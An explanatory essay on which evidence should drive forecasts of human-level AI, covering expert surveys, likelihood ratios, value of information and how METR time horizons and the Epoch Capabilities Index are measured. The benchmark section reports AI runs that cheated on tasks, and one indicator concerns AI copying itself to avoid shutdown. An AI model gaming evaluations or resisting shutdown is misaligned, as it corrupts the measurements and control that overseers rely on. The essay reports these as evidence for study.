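# Which evidence should drive forecasts of human-level AI: deployment, benchmarks or research milestones

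## Choosing the event to forecast and the evidence available

Human-level AI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The systems closest to it are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data, and agents, which are language models that operate software and carry out tasks with many steps. Governments, investors and AI companies plan around guesses about when such systems will match people, and those guesses vary widely.

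A forecaster has to choose the event first, because it determines which evidence is relevant. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, said it expected AI to outclass the best human AI researchers during 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). That same month, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave 2040 as his median date for full automation, meaning he thinks it is as likely as not to have happened by then (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil and the AI Futures Project know the same facts, but they disagree partly about which facts matter and partly because they have different events in mind.

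### Turning "human-level AI" into a test

A survey of AI researchers shows how much the wording of the event matters. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others about "full automation of labour", when machines can do the same for every occupation. The combined forecast gave an even chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

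The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are almost 70 years apart, although they should be close because occupations consist of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not establish the reason for the gap. Respondents who got the occupation question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made them more cautious. Some may not have considered physical work until they read the word "occupation". The forecasts also varied with the form of the question. Researchers who named the year in which machine intelligence would reach a given probability put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for given years put it 34 years away.

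If careful definitions leave that much room, a loose phrase leaves more. Forecasters have therefore settled on several narrower events.

| Event | Test | Ability or effect? |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | Ability, including physical work |
| Replacement of 99% of fully remote jobs | AI could take over 99 in 100 of the jobs people now do entirely at a distance | Ability |
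| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools | Ability in one trade |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI | Ability in one profession |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Ability |
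| Rapid economic growth | Output grows by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row | Effect on the economy |

The remote-job test comes from a November 2023 dialogue between Erdil, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI from the growth of computing power. It excludes plumbing and surgery but includes a lot of mundane office work, such as chasing a missing invoice. The AI Futures Project uses the next three events in the table. Two of them depend on what a company would choose if it were forced to, which is concrete, but outsiders cannot observe it. The growth test is public, and statisticians will eventually settle it. Erdil and Barnett used it in a 2025 podcast at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, where both then worked.

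### Being able to do the job and doing it

Every test in the table except the last concerns what AI could do. Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and they counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. AI contributes to economic growth only when people use it. The delay between feasibility and use is called the diffusion lag, and forecasters disagree widely about its length.

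Matthew Barnett, the more bullish speaker in the Epoch AI conversation, gave rough, separate forecasts for AI capabilities and the economic growth they might produce. He was only 70 to 80% sure that a system that matched humans at everything and was affordable to run would lead to economic growth above 30% a year. His median for the necessary capabilities was 10 to 15 years away, and his median for the growth itself was about 20 years or slightly more. Quoting either median alone as "Barnett's AGI date" omits the other forecast.

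In medicine, for example, AI may well find candidate drugs faster, yet clinical trials still take years, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) point out in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. Someone forecasting AI's scientific ability should look at the candidate drugs, but someone forecasting how many patients will be cured also has to consider regulators, hospitals and whether trials can be shortened.

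How useful a figure is also depends on the event being forecast. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, was earning revenue at a rate of $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Wiblin in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Suppose the event is the United States economy growing by more than 5% a year. The economy produces roughly $30 trillion annually and usually grows by 2 or 3%, so exceeding 5% would take roughly $750 billion of additional output every year on top of the normal increase. Anthropic's revenue is about 6% of that amount. What customers pay for AI is imperfect evidence of how much output AI adds, but it bears directly on this forecast.

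Revenue is of limited use for forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive. A company could reach that milestone with a model it has never sold, and it could increase its revenue tenfold by selling existing coding tools to more firms without getting any closer. Revenue is still some evidence, because it pays for chips and experiments and because customers rarely spend billions on tools that do not work. But a direct measurement of how fast research is moving inside an AI company would be far more useful.

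### Deployment, benchmarks and research milestones

Deployment is paid or practical use of AI, and forecasters track it through revenue, adoption, output and employment. They most often quote annualised revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's $47 billion therefore means that the company took in a little under $4 billion in one month. For a company growing this quickly, annualised revenue is much higher than actual revenue over the past year, and it will also overstate the coming year's revenue if customers leave. Prices can also be evidence of deployment. Wiblin notes that the cost of renting an Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by half between December 2025 and July 2026, although ageing chips normally get cheaper. The most likely reason is that demand for AI was growing faster than the supply of chips.

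A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Since a score of 80% means little to anyone who has not seen the questions, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, converts results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Its tasks are mostly well-specified software and machine-learning jobs. At the 50% rate, an AI with a time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on jobs that would take a skilled person eight hours. The AI may finish such a job in minutes, and it cannot necessarily work unattended for a whole day. By METR's rule of thumb, as Wiblin reports it, the AI always manages about a third of such tasks, sometimes manages another third and never manages the rest. In July 2026 the best models were often completing tasks that would take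 a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR was running out of tasks long enough to test them.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is broader. Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks in many subjects into a single score, which puts a model that is strong in mathematics and one that is strong in programming on the same scale. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra drew level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index in November 2026. ECI scores rank models and give a trend to follow, but they have no natural unit, and no particular score shows that a model can replace an accountant.

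Research milestones are single feats that someone has named as signs of progress. An obvious example is solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in 88 hours, as Patel (2026) recounts in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researchers who answered the 2023 survey had put such a feat about 27 years away. A milestone is vivid and hard to dispute, but it happens only once, so it can't show a trend by itself.

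Some of the most influential recent evidence fits more than one of these categories. METR spent three months inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. This is evidence of deployment because people were using AI for real work, but that work was the developer's own AI research.

### Who trusts which evidence

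The forum post *Five Hinge‑Questions That Decide Whether AGI Is Five Years Away or Twenty* lists five disagreements, the first of which is over which curve to extrapolate. People who expect human-level AI soon tend to extrapolate computing power, algorithmic efficiency and benchmark scores. People who expect it later prefer revenue and the amount of work AI has actually taken over. The post's author leaned towards the later dates, partly because no language model had yet produced a peer-reviewed theorem from start to finish. AI systems have since settled hundreds of open mathematical questions, so that argument no longer holds, but the disagreement over which curve to use remains.

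The AI Futures Project extrapolates from trends, and its forecast dates have become much earlier. In August 2026 Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The forecasters extended several trends, including employees' reports of how much AI helps them and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and most of the resulting dates fell between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But the largest single reason for the change was METR's work at Anthropic. Cotra also reasons from trends but reaches later dates. In the 2023 dialogue, her timelines were about three times as long as Kokotajlo's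 and a third as long as Erdil's.

Erdil is the clearest example of a forecaster who looks to economic effects. In 2025 he told Barnett that the most informative development of the previous year was AI companies' revenue, which had grown faster than he expected, and that progress in mathematics seemed almost irrelevant. He reasoned that mathematicians earn a tiny share of all wages, while most jobs depend on abilities too common to be admired, such as adjusting a plan when circumstances change. He saw AI improving much more slowly at these. At the time, he thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away.

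Erdil has also shortened his forecast. His median for full automation is now 2040, which roughly halves the wait he previously expected, even though full automation sounds like a broader event than the one he forecast before. He gives around a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. In their November conversation, hosted by Patel, Erdil attributed the remaining gap to their disagreement over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI fast enough to make years of progress in months without more chips or real-world data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this to consider it likely soon. Revenue will not resolve that disagreement, which is one reason measurements from inside the laboratories now attract so much attention.

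Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who brought them together, used to hold a view closer to Erdil's. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. The mathematical results and the finding at Anthropic did much to persuade him, because he thinks AI research consists largely of well-defined problems with measurable answers, and current systems excel at those. His forecast depends on the job, however, and he has kept his older view of ordinary work. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he maintains that today's models lack basic learning abilities, that this makes them less productive, and that anyone who thinks GPT-6 could already automate all office work is badly wrong.

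The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have changed their position less. They set it out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think AI, like electricity, will be transformative but slow to spread through an economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued in July that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, though he allowed that self-improving AI might break the historical pattern. By November he and Kapoor expected capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still thought that people and organisations would set the pace of change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

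A third group expects progress to depend on ideas that nobody has yet made work. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and now runs AMI Labs, said in Seoul in October 2026 that the next breakthrough would come from "world models", systems that predict how their actions will change their physical surroundings. He observed that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores a ten-year-old can do untrained, as Jo (2026) reported in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*. At the same event he said that current AI mostly replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*.

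François Chollet said in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years by drawing the field into language models. Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize, a contest whose puzzles test how well a system learns something new. Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted the remark again in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, but it predates the agents and mathematical results of 2026 and is a poor guide to interpreting them. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long made the related argument that neural networks must be combined with explicit symbolic reasoning to become reliable.

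Recent events fit poorly with this group's view. Useful coding agents arrived at the end of 2025 with, as far as Wiblin could tell, no progress on world models or on learning continually from experience, two of the supposed obstacles. Patel makes a similar point about mathematics, that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without first learning to ask deep questions of its own. Neither example shows progress in robotics. A machine that cannot tidy a kitchen does not qualify as high-level machine intelligence, but that failure is almost no evidence against a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving next year.

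## Testing whether a signal is informative

Robots' failure at housework is poor evidence about when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, because robots would probably be failing whether that was one year away or twenty. The same reasoning applies to any signal, meaning any observable fact or trend used to update a forecast. The likelihood ratio measures how informative a signal is. It is the probability of seeing the signal if human-level AI is near, divided by the probability of seeing it if human-level AI is far.

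Bayes' rule gives the size of the update, and it is simplest in odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

With N for "near", F for "far" and S for the signal, that is:

P(N | S) / P(F | S) = P(N) / P(F) × P(S | N) / P(S | F)

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. A new product then appears. She would have given it a 60% chance of existing by now if human-level AI were coming by 2030, and a 20% chance if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 3, which raises her odds to 3 to 4 and her forecast to 43%. Someone who started at 1% and used the same ratio would rise only to about 3%. A ratio of 1 leaves a forecast unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

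The formula does not include how impressive a signal is. Even a very impressive feat has a likelihood ratio close to 1 if it was about equally likely whether human-level AI is near or far off.

### What else a signal needs

A signal with a high likelihood ratio is still useless if it comes too late. The arrival of human-level AI, for example, would be conclusive evidence but would leave no time to plan for it. Forecasters usually have to accept weaker evidence to get an earlier warning.

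It also helps to know what value a measure will have when the forecast event happens. Otherwise a forecaster can watch it rise for years without learning how far it has to go. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan discussed the writer Steve Newman's proposal to track the share of live issues on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that AI resolves instead of people. An issue is a reported bug or a requested feature. Cotra called the measure a "Red Queen's race", because once AI can handle one kind of issue, programmers give it every issue of that kind, leaving only those it cannot handle. So no particular share marks the point at which AI has matched human programmers.

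Companies can also improve a number without getting closer to human-level AI, for example by cutting prices to win users or training a model on tasks that resemble a test. Playing an unfamiliar video game well at the first attempt is strong evidence of general ability if the AI has seen nothing similar, but weak evidence if it has practised on hundreds of similar games. Outsiders often cannot tell which is true, because companies do not disclose everything they train on. For that reason, Cotra had not found a satisfactory measure of how efficiently models learn new things, although she considered this one of the most useful things to know.

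### How three forecasters said they would update

Forecasters rarely state in advance how much a signal would change their forecasts. Habryka's *AI Timelines*, the November 2023 dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, is an exception. Kokotajlo wrote a scenario in six dated stages, ending with superintelligence in the third quarter of 2026, and all three gave the probability they would assign to AGI by 2027 at each stage. Kokotajlo later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of his median forecast.

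The table gives their answers, with the likelihood ratio each implies in brackets. For example, Cotra went from 50% to 75% at stage 4, so her odds rose from 1:1 to 3:1, a ratio of 3.

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. A larger model can operate a computer (Q1 2024) | 50% (1.0) | 28% (1.6) | 6% (1.0) |
| 2. Developers turn it into a popular general assistant (Q3 2024) | 65% (1.9) | 37% (1.5) | 12% (2.1) |
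| 3. A still larger model plays some games decently at the first try (Q1 2025) | 70% (1.3) | 50% (1.7) | 15% (1.3) |
| 4. Millions of people use AI as a coworker (Q3 2025) | 90% (3.9) | 75% (3.0) | 30% (2.4) |
| 5. AI does nearly all the research at the company that built it (Q1 2026) | 95% (2.1) | 87% (2.2) | 95% (44) |

Stage 1 did not change Kokotajlo's or Erdil's forecast at all. One expected AGI soon and the other did not, but both expected a bigger and better model within months, so its release was not evidence for one view over the other.

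Up to stage 4, the three interpreted the evidence in much the same way. Multiplying the ratios for the first four stages gives 9 for Kokotajlo, 12 for Cotra and about 7 for Erdil. The ratios can be multiplied because each answer assumes that the earlier stages have already happened. Their forecasts differed mainly because they started from different odds: 1 to 1 for Kokotajlo, 1 to 4 for Cotra and about 1 to 16 for Erdil. News of AI coworkers would have changed Erdil's forecast but not brought it closer to Kokotajlo's. The gap between their forecasts was 44 percentage points before the scenario began and 60 points after stage 4.

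Stage 5, automated AI research, closed the gap completely. It only about doubled the odds for Kokotajlo and Cotra, who by then already thought AGI likely, but it multiplied Erdil's by 44. On these figures, it is by far the best signal for changing a sceptic's mind.

Erdil's number, however, depends on how he read one phrase. Kokotajlo had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", and Erdil took this to include everything involved in running an AI company. He could not imagine a machine doing that without already being AGI, so the signal was nearly the same as the event. When the others pointed out that the AI might be doing only the research, he said that his forecast would then be far below 95%, and that stage 5 might change it slightly or not at all. His ratio could therefore be 44 on the broad reading or close to 1 on the narrower one. In 2026, AI companies have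 reported automating research tasks, which fits the narrower reading.

Even on the broad reading, the 44 is imprecise. It would have been 21 if Erdil had answered 90% instead of 95%, because ratios calculated from probabilities near 0 or 100% are very sensitive to rounding.

Stage 4 has a different problem, because it combines two signals. The first is evidence from deployment: millions of people treat the AI as a coworker and trust it with their passwords and shopping. The second is evidence about the speed of AI research: researchers at the leading companies are said to be about twice as productive. Either could happen without the other, but Kokotajlo's ratio of 3.9 applies only to the two together. One participant in the dialogue complained that the stages were too vague for anyone to decide later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed and said he had written them in a hurry.

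The dates matter too. The question was about AGI by 2027, and stage 4 was supposed to happen more than a year before that deadline. If it happened in December 2026 instead, it would be much weaker evidence for AGI by then, though it might be just as good evidence for AGI by 2030.

### When an expected product does not appear

In an early 2025 discussion with Kokotajlo in the comments beneath Habryka's dialogue, Cotra said she had expected a personal assistant good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping before AI could handle programming tasks of an hour or more. The programming ability came first, and there was still no assistant she wanted to use. She argued that if a working assistant in 2024 would have been some evidence for AGI soon, its absence had to be some evidence against that.

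If a signal is more probable when AGI is near than when it is far, its absence is evidence that AGI is far. The strength of that evidence depends on how confidently the forecaster expected the signal. A forecaster might have given a working assistant an 80% probability of existing by the end of 2024 if AGI was coming by 2027, and a 30% probability if it was not. The likelihood ratio for the assistant's absence is then 20% divided by 70%, or 0.29, which cuts the odds of AGI by 2027 by about 70%. If the forecaster's probabilities were instead 15% and 10%, the ratio is 0.94, and the assistant's absence barely changes the odds.

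Kokotajlo's position was like the latter. In forecasts he wrote in 2021, he expected widely useful assistants to arrive only a year or two before superintelligence. He reasoned that a company with two years' experience of running a popular assistant should be able to build a version that dramatically sped up its own research. So if AGI was coming in 2027, there was no reason to expect the assistants in 2024. They should have arrived by about 2026, however, and their absence after that would have been evidence against his model.

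Cotra placed herself between Kokotajlo and the many people who thought superintelligence by 2027 would require working assistants by 2024. She said that if the assistants had appeared alongside the unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks, she would have had the same timelines as Kokotajlo.

She had a similar exchange with Narayanan that April. He said that a general-purpose assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would be "a big shift" for him, because its makers would have had to solve unreliability, high costs and vulnerability to malicious instructions all at once. He believes that AI has to learn much of what it needs through use in the real world, so useful products should come well before anything more powerful. Cotra worried that companies might skip the assistant, because it was hard to build at the time and would become much easier once AI had sped up research. A company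 racing towards superintelligence might therefore focus on research and release just enough products to keep investors interested.

If Cotra's worry is right, a shortage of good consumer products is about as likely if superintelligence is two years away as if it is twenty years away, but if Narayanan is right, the shortage is good evidence for a long wait. Anyone who cites a missing product therefore has to explain why it should have arrived before superintelligence, because otherwise we can't assign a likelihood ratio to its absence.

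### Ranking signals by expected information

A likelihood ratio shows how far a signal would move a forecaster if it appeared. Someone deciding what to monitor also has to consider how likely it is to appear at all. Value of information takes account of both. The calculation begins with the forecaster's present uncertainty about the outcome, measured as entropy. For an outcome with probability p, the entropy is:

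H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The value of a signal is the average fall in entropy that the forecaster expects from learning whether the signal has occurred. Dividing this by the starting entropy gives the share of the uncertainty that the signal is expected to remove.

A forecaster who gives human-level AI by 2030 a 20% chance could watch for either of two signals. One has a 1% chance of occurring and would raise her forecast to 90%, a likelihood ratio of 36. The other has a 40% chance of occurring and would raise it to 35%, a ratio of about 2. On average, the less likely signal removes about 2% of her uncertainty and the more likely one about 9%. Nearly half of that 9% comes from the chance that the signal doesn't appear, which would lower her forecast to 10%.

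The Forecasting Research Institute applied this measure to AI in two projects published in 2024. For one of them, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and related risks and three superforecasters, generalists with excellent records of prediction. They asked each person which events would most change their mind about AI risk, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters who doubted the danger and eleven experts who feared it then rated a shortlist. In the superforecasters' ratings, the interview questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

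However, they were forecasting whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, which limits what the ratings can show about timelines. Human-level AI was itself one of the indicators. The table lists the four indicators most relevant to the dispute over deployment and tests.

| Indicator | Superforecasters: chance it happens | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: chance it happens | Experts: uncertainty removed |
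|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years before 2030 | 33% | 1.68% | 17% | 0.64% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet before 2030 | 43% | 0.27% | 57% | 0.15% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own by 2030 | 35% | 0.02% | 54% | 0.98% |
| AI reaches parity with human intelligence before 2040 | 53% | 0.14% | 60% | 4.19% |

The superforecasters thought parity slightly more likely than not, but they would have learned almost nothing about extinction from it. They expected to learn far more from revenue than from AI shopping by itself, while the experts expected to learn more from AI shopping. Neither group expected to learn much from the Turing test, in which an AI tries to pass for a person in conversation.

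McCaslin and colleagues asked some of their collaborators, who knew the experts' views well, to predict which questions the experts would find informative. To check this filtering, they added the question about AI purchases to the shortlist, picking it at random from those that had scored badly. The experts ranked it second of the seven questions they rated for 2030, so even people who know a group well can be wrong about which evidence would persuade it.

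The rankings are weakly supported. Only four to six experts rated each question, and no difference between any two questions was statistically significant. Among questions resolving by 2030, a scenario in which AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing scored highest, largely because of one superforecaster. That person gave the scenario a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the probability of extinction a hundredfold. A more robust pattern among the experts was that questions resolving by 2030, which would give earlier warning, removed an average of only 0.63% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for questions resolving between 2040 and 2070.

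The institute's other project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in 2023 to find near-term questions that would narrow their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups when it resolved in 2030. A strong candidate was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said a real demonstration would affect them more than theory, and the worried group said several more years without one would reassure them. AI's near-term economic effects and many advances in capability mattered little to either side.

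That last result has little bearing on whether revenue or benchmarks can help forecast timelines. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how dangerous such AI would be and how soon it would become far more capable than people. Faster economic growth could leave someone's view of extinction unchanged and still bring forward their date for human-level AI. Neither project rated indicators by how informative they were about that date.

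### Finding signals by comparing scenarios

Comparing scenarios is an easier way to look for useful signals. In early 2025, Steve Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he could defend in *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* and listed the visible differences between them. Anything expected on only one path should have a likelihood ratio well away from 1, even if nobody calculates it.

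On Newman's slow path, AI keeps improving at self-contained problems with clear answers, but agents lose track of longer, messier work, and the world has not changed drastically by 2035. On the fast path, the training methods that worked for mathematics and programming also work for tasks without clear answers, and agents become truly useful in 2026. Newman defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Even on the fast path, he found it hard to imagine AGI before the end of 2028 without several lucky breakthroughs.

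His signals include wide adoption of agents, customers giving AI steadily longer tasks, AI becoming harder to trick, rising spending on data centres, and at least one fundamental advance a year. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of these in 2025 and nearly all in 2026. Some of the signals meet the practical conditions better than others. Spending on data centres is easy to measure, but no level of spending would show that AGI has arrived. Whether a new technique counts as a fundamental advance is a matter of opinion, and people who already expect AGI soon are likely to count more of them.

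Newman distinguished between causes of slow adoption. If regulation or entrenched interests keep AI out of hospitals and law firms, that is little evidence about how fast AI is improving, provided that nothing similar holds back the companies developing it. Slow adoption caused by inertia is more informative, because a sufficiently flexible AI should adapt to the way an office already works, as a capable new employee does. If firms still have to reorganise before they can use AI, it probably lacks some of that flexibility.

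The signal he considered most important was how much AI speeds up AI research. His slow path already had AI doubling the speed of the researchers looking for breakthroughs. Kokotajlo had included a rough doubling of researchers' productivity in stage 4, which raised his probability from 70% to 90%. A doubling would therefore fit both a world without AGI in 2035 and a world about to get it. A larger speed-up would distinguish the two better, as would evidence about whether AI was finding new ideas or only carrying out people's ideas faster. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before is stronger evidence than the doubling in either scenario, because it refers to the company's overall progress, which is harder to speed up than its researchers' work.

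Newman doubted that anyone outside the leading companies could see this signal. Cotra asked Narayanan whether he would change his view of how suddenly AI's effects might reach the rest of the world if outsiders could see it, and internal records showed AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. He said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed. METR's work at Anthropic gave outsiders part of that picture, but its estimate concerned speed, while Narayanan was responding to how much authority companies gave their AI in Cotra's scenario.

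## Extrapolating benchmark scores

A new model's benchmark scores usually appear within weeks of its release, and outsiders can often check them. By contrast, METR needed Anthropic's permission and three months inside the company to estimate how fast it was progressing. Benchmark scores have also risen along fairly smooth curves for years. A forecaster who extends one of these curves assumes that it will keep its shape and that some point on it corresponds to the event being forecast.

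### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires specialists in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. In the original study, they earned more for speed or success and had at most eight hours, according to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person took two hours and another took eight, it counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

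The AI then attempts each task six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Automatic checks determine whether each attempt succeeded, and reviewers examine suspicious attempts for cheating.

METR next fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100% success on the shortest tasks towards 0% on the longest. In simplified form, the predicted chance of success on a task that takes people t hours is:

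p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because p equals one half when t equals h, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%, is h / 4^(1/b).

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026, has a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, so b is about 0.8. On this curve, the model should succeed at about 91% of one-hour tasks and 34% of forty-hour tasks.

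Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives these values from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
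| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The 80% horizon is a tenth to a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and models can rank differently on the two. Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon. The 80% figure is the better measure of how much work an AI could do without supervision.

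The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. METR's fit to the models released since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, or a little over four months (95% interval 104 to 158 days). On 20 November 2026, METR updated the measurements with results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months.

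### How far the tasks can measure

Time-horizon estimates for the newest models are much less certain than the smooth curve suggests. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because only 5 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people that long. A model that solves most of these long tasks could have a horizon of 20 hours or 60, and there are too few harder tasks to tell which. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", as Understanding AI reported.

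Cheating makes benchmark scores even harder to extrapolate. METR reviewed runs that had been scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate. In June it could not produce a usable time horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

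The November task set includes much longer jobs, so it can measure longer time horizons. But METR mostly had to estimate how long those jobs would take people, because paying several experts to spend a month on the same task is expensive. These estimates matter more as horizons grow.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. For example, METR averages only successful attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it is. Taking failures into account raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the variation between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR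 gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the doubling time.

*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in METR's own statistical model. Correcting it lowered recent 50% time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. Modelling choices matter more as AI systems approach the limit of the tasks.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins tests together

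Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum for it to distinguish between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported three such scores in September 2026: 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, 99.9% on the ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. Extrapolating scores on any of these tests therefore can't help forecast what models will be able to do in 2028.

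Epoch AI links 41 benchmarks through the models tested on more than one of them. Suppose an old model scores 90% on an easy test and 10% on a hard one, while a new model scores 99% and 60%. The old model's scores show how much harder the second test is. The new model's 60% then places it well above the old one, although the easy test barely separates them. Researchers can use a chain of overlapping tests to compare models released years apart that have no useful test in common.

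Epoch AI does this with item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_b (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the model's capability, or ECI score. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a_b determines how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI estimates all of these together, choosing the values that best reproduce the known results.

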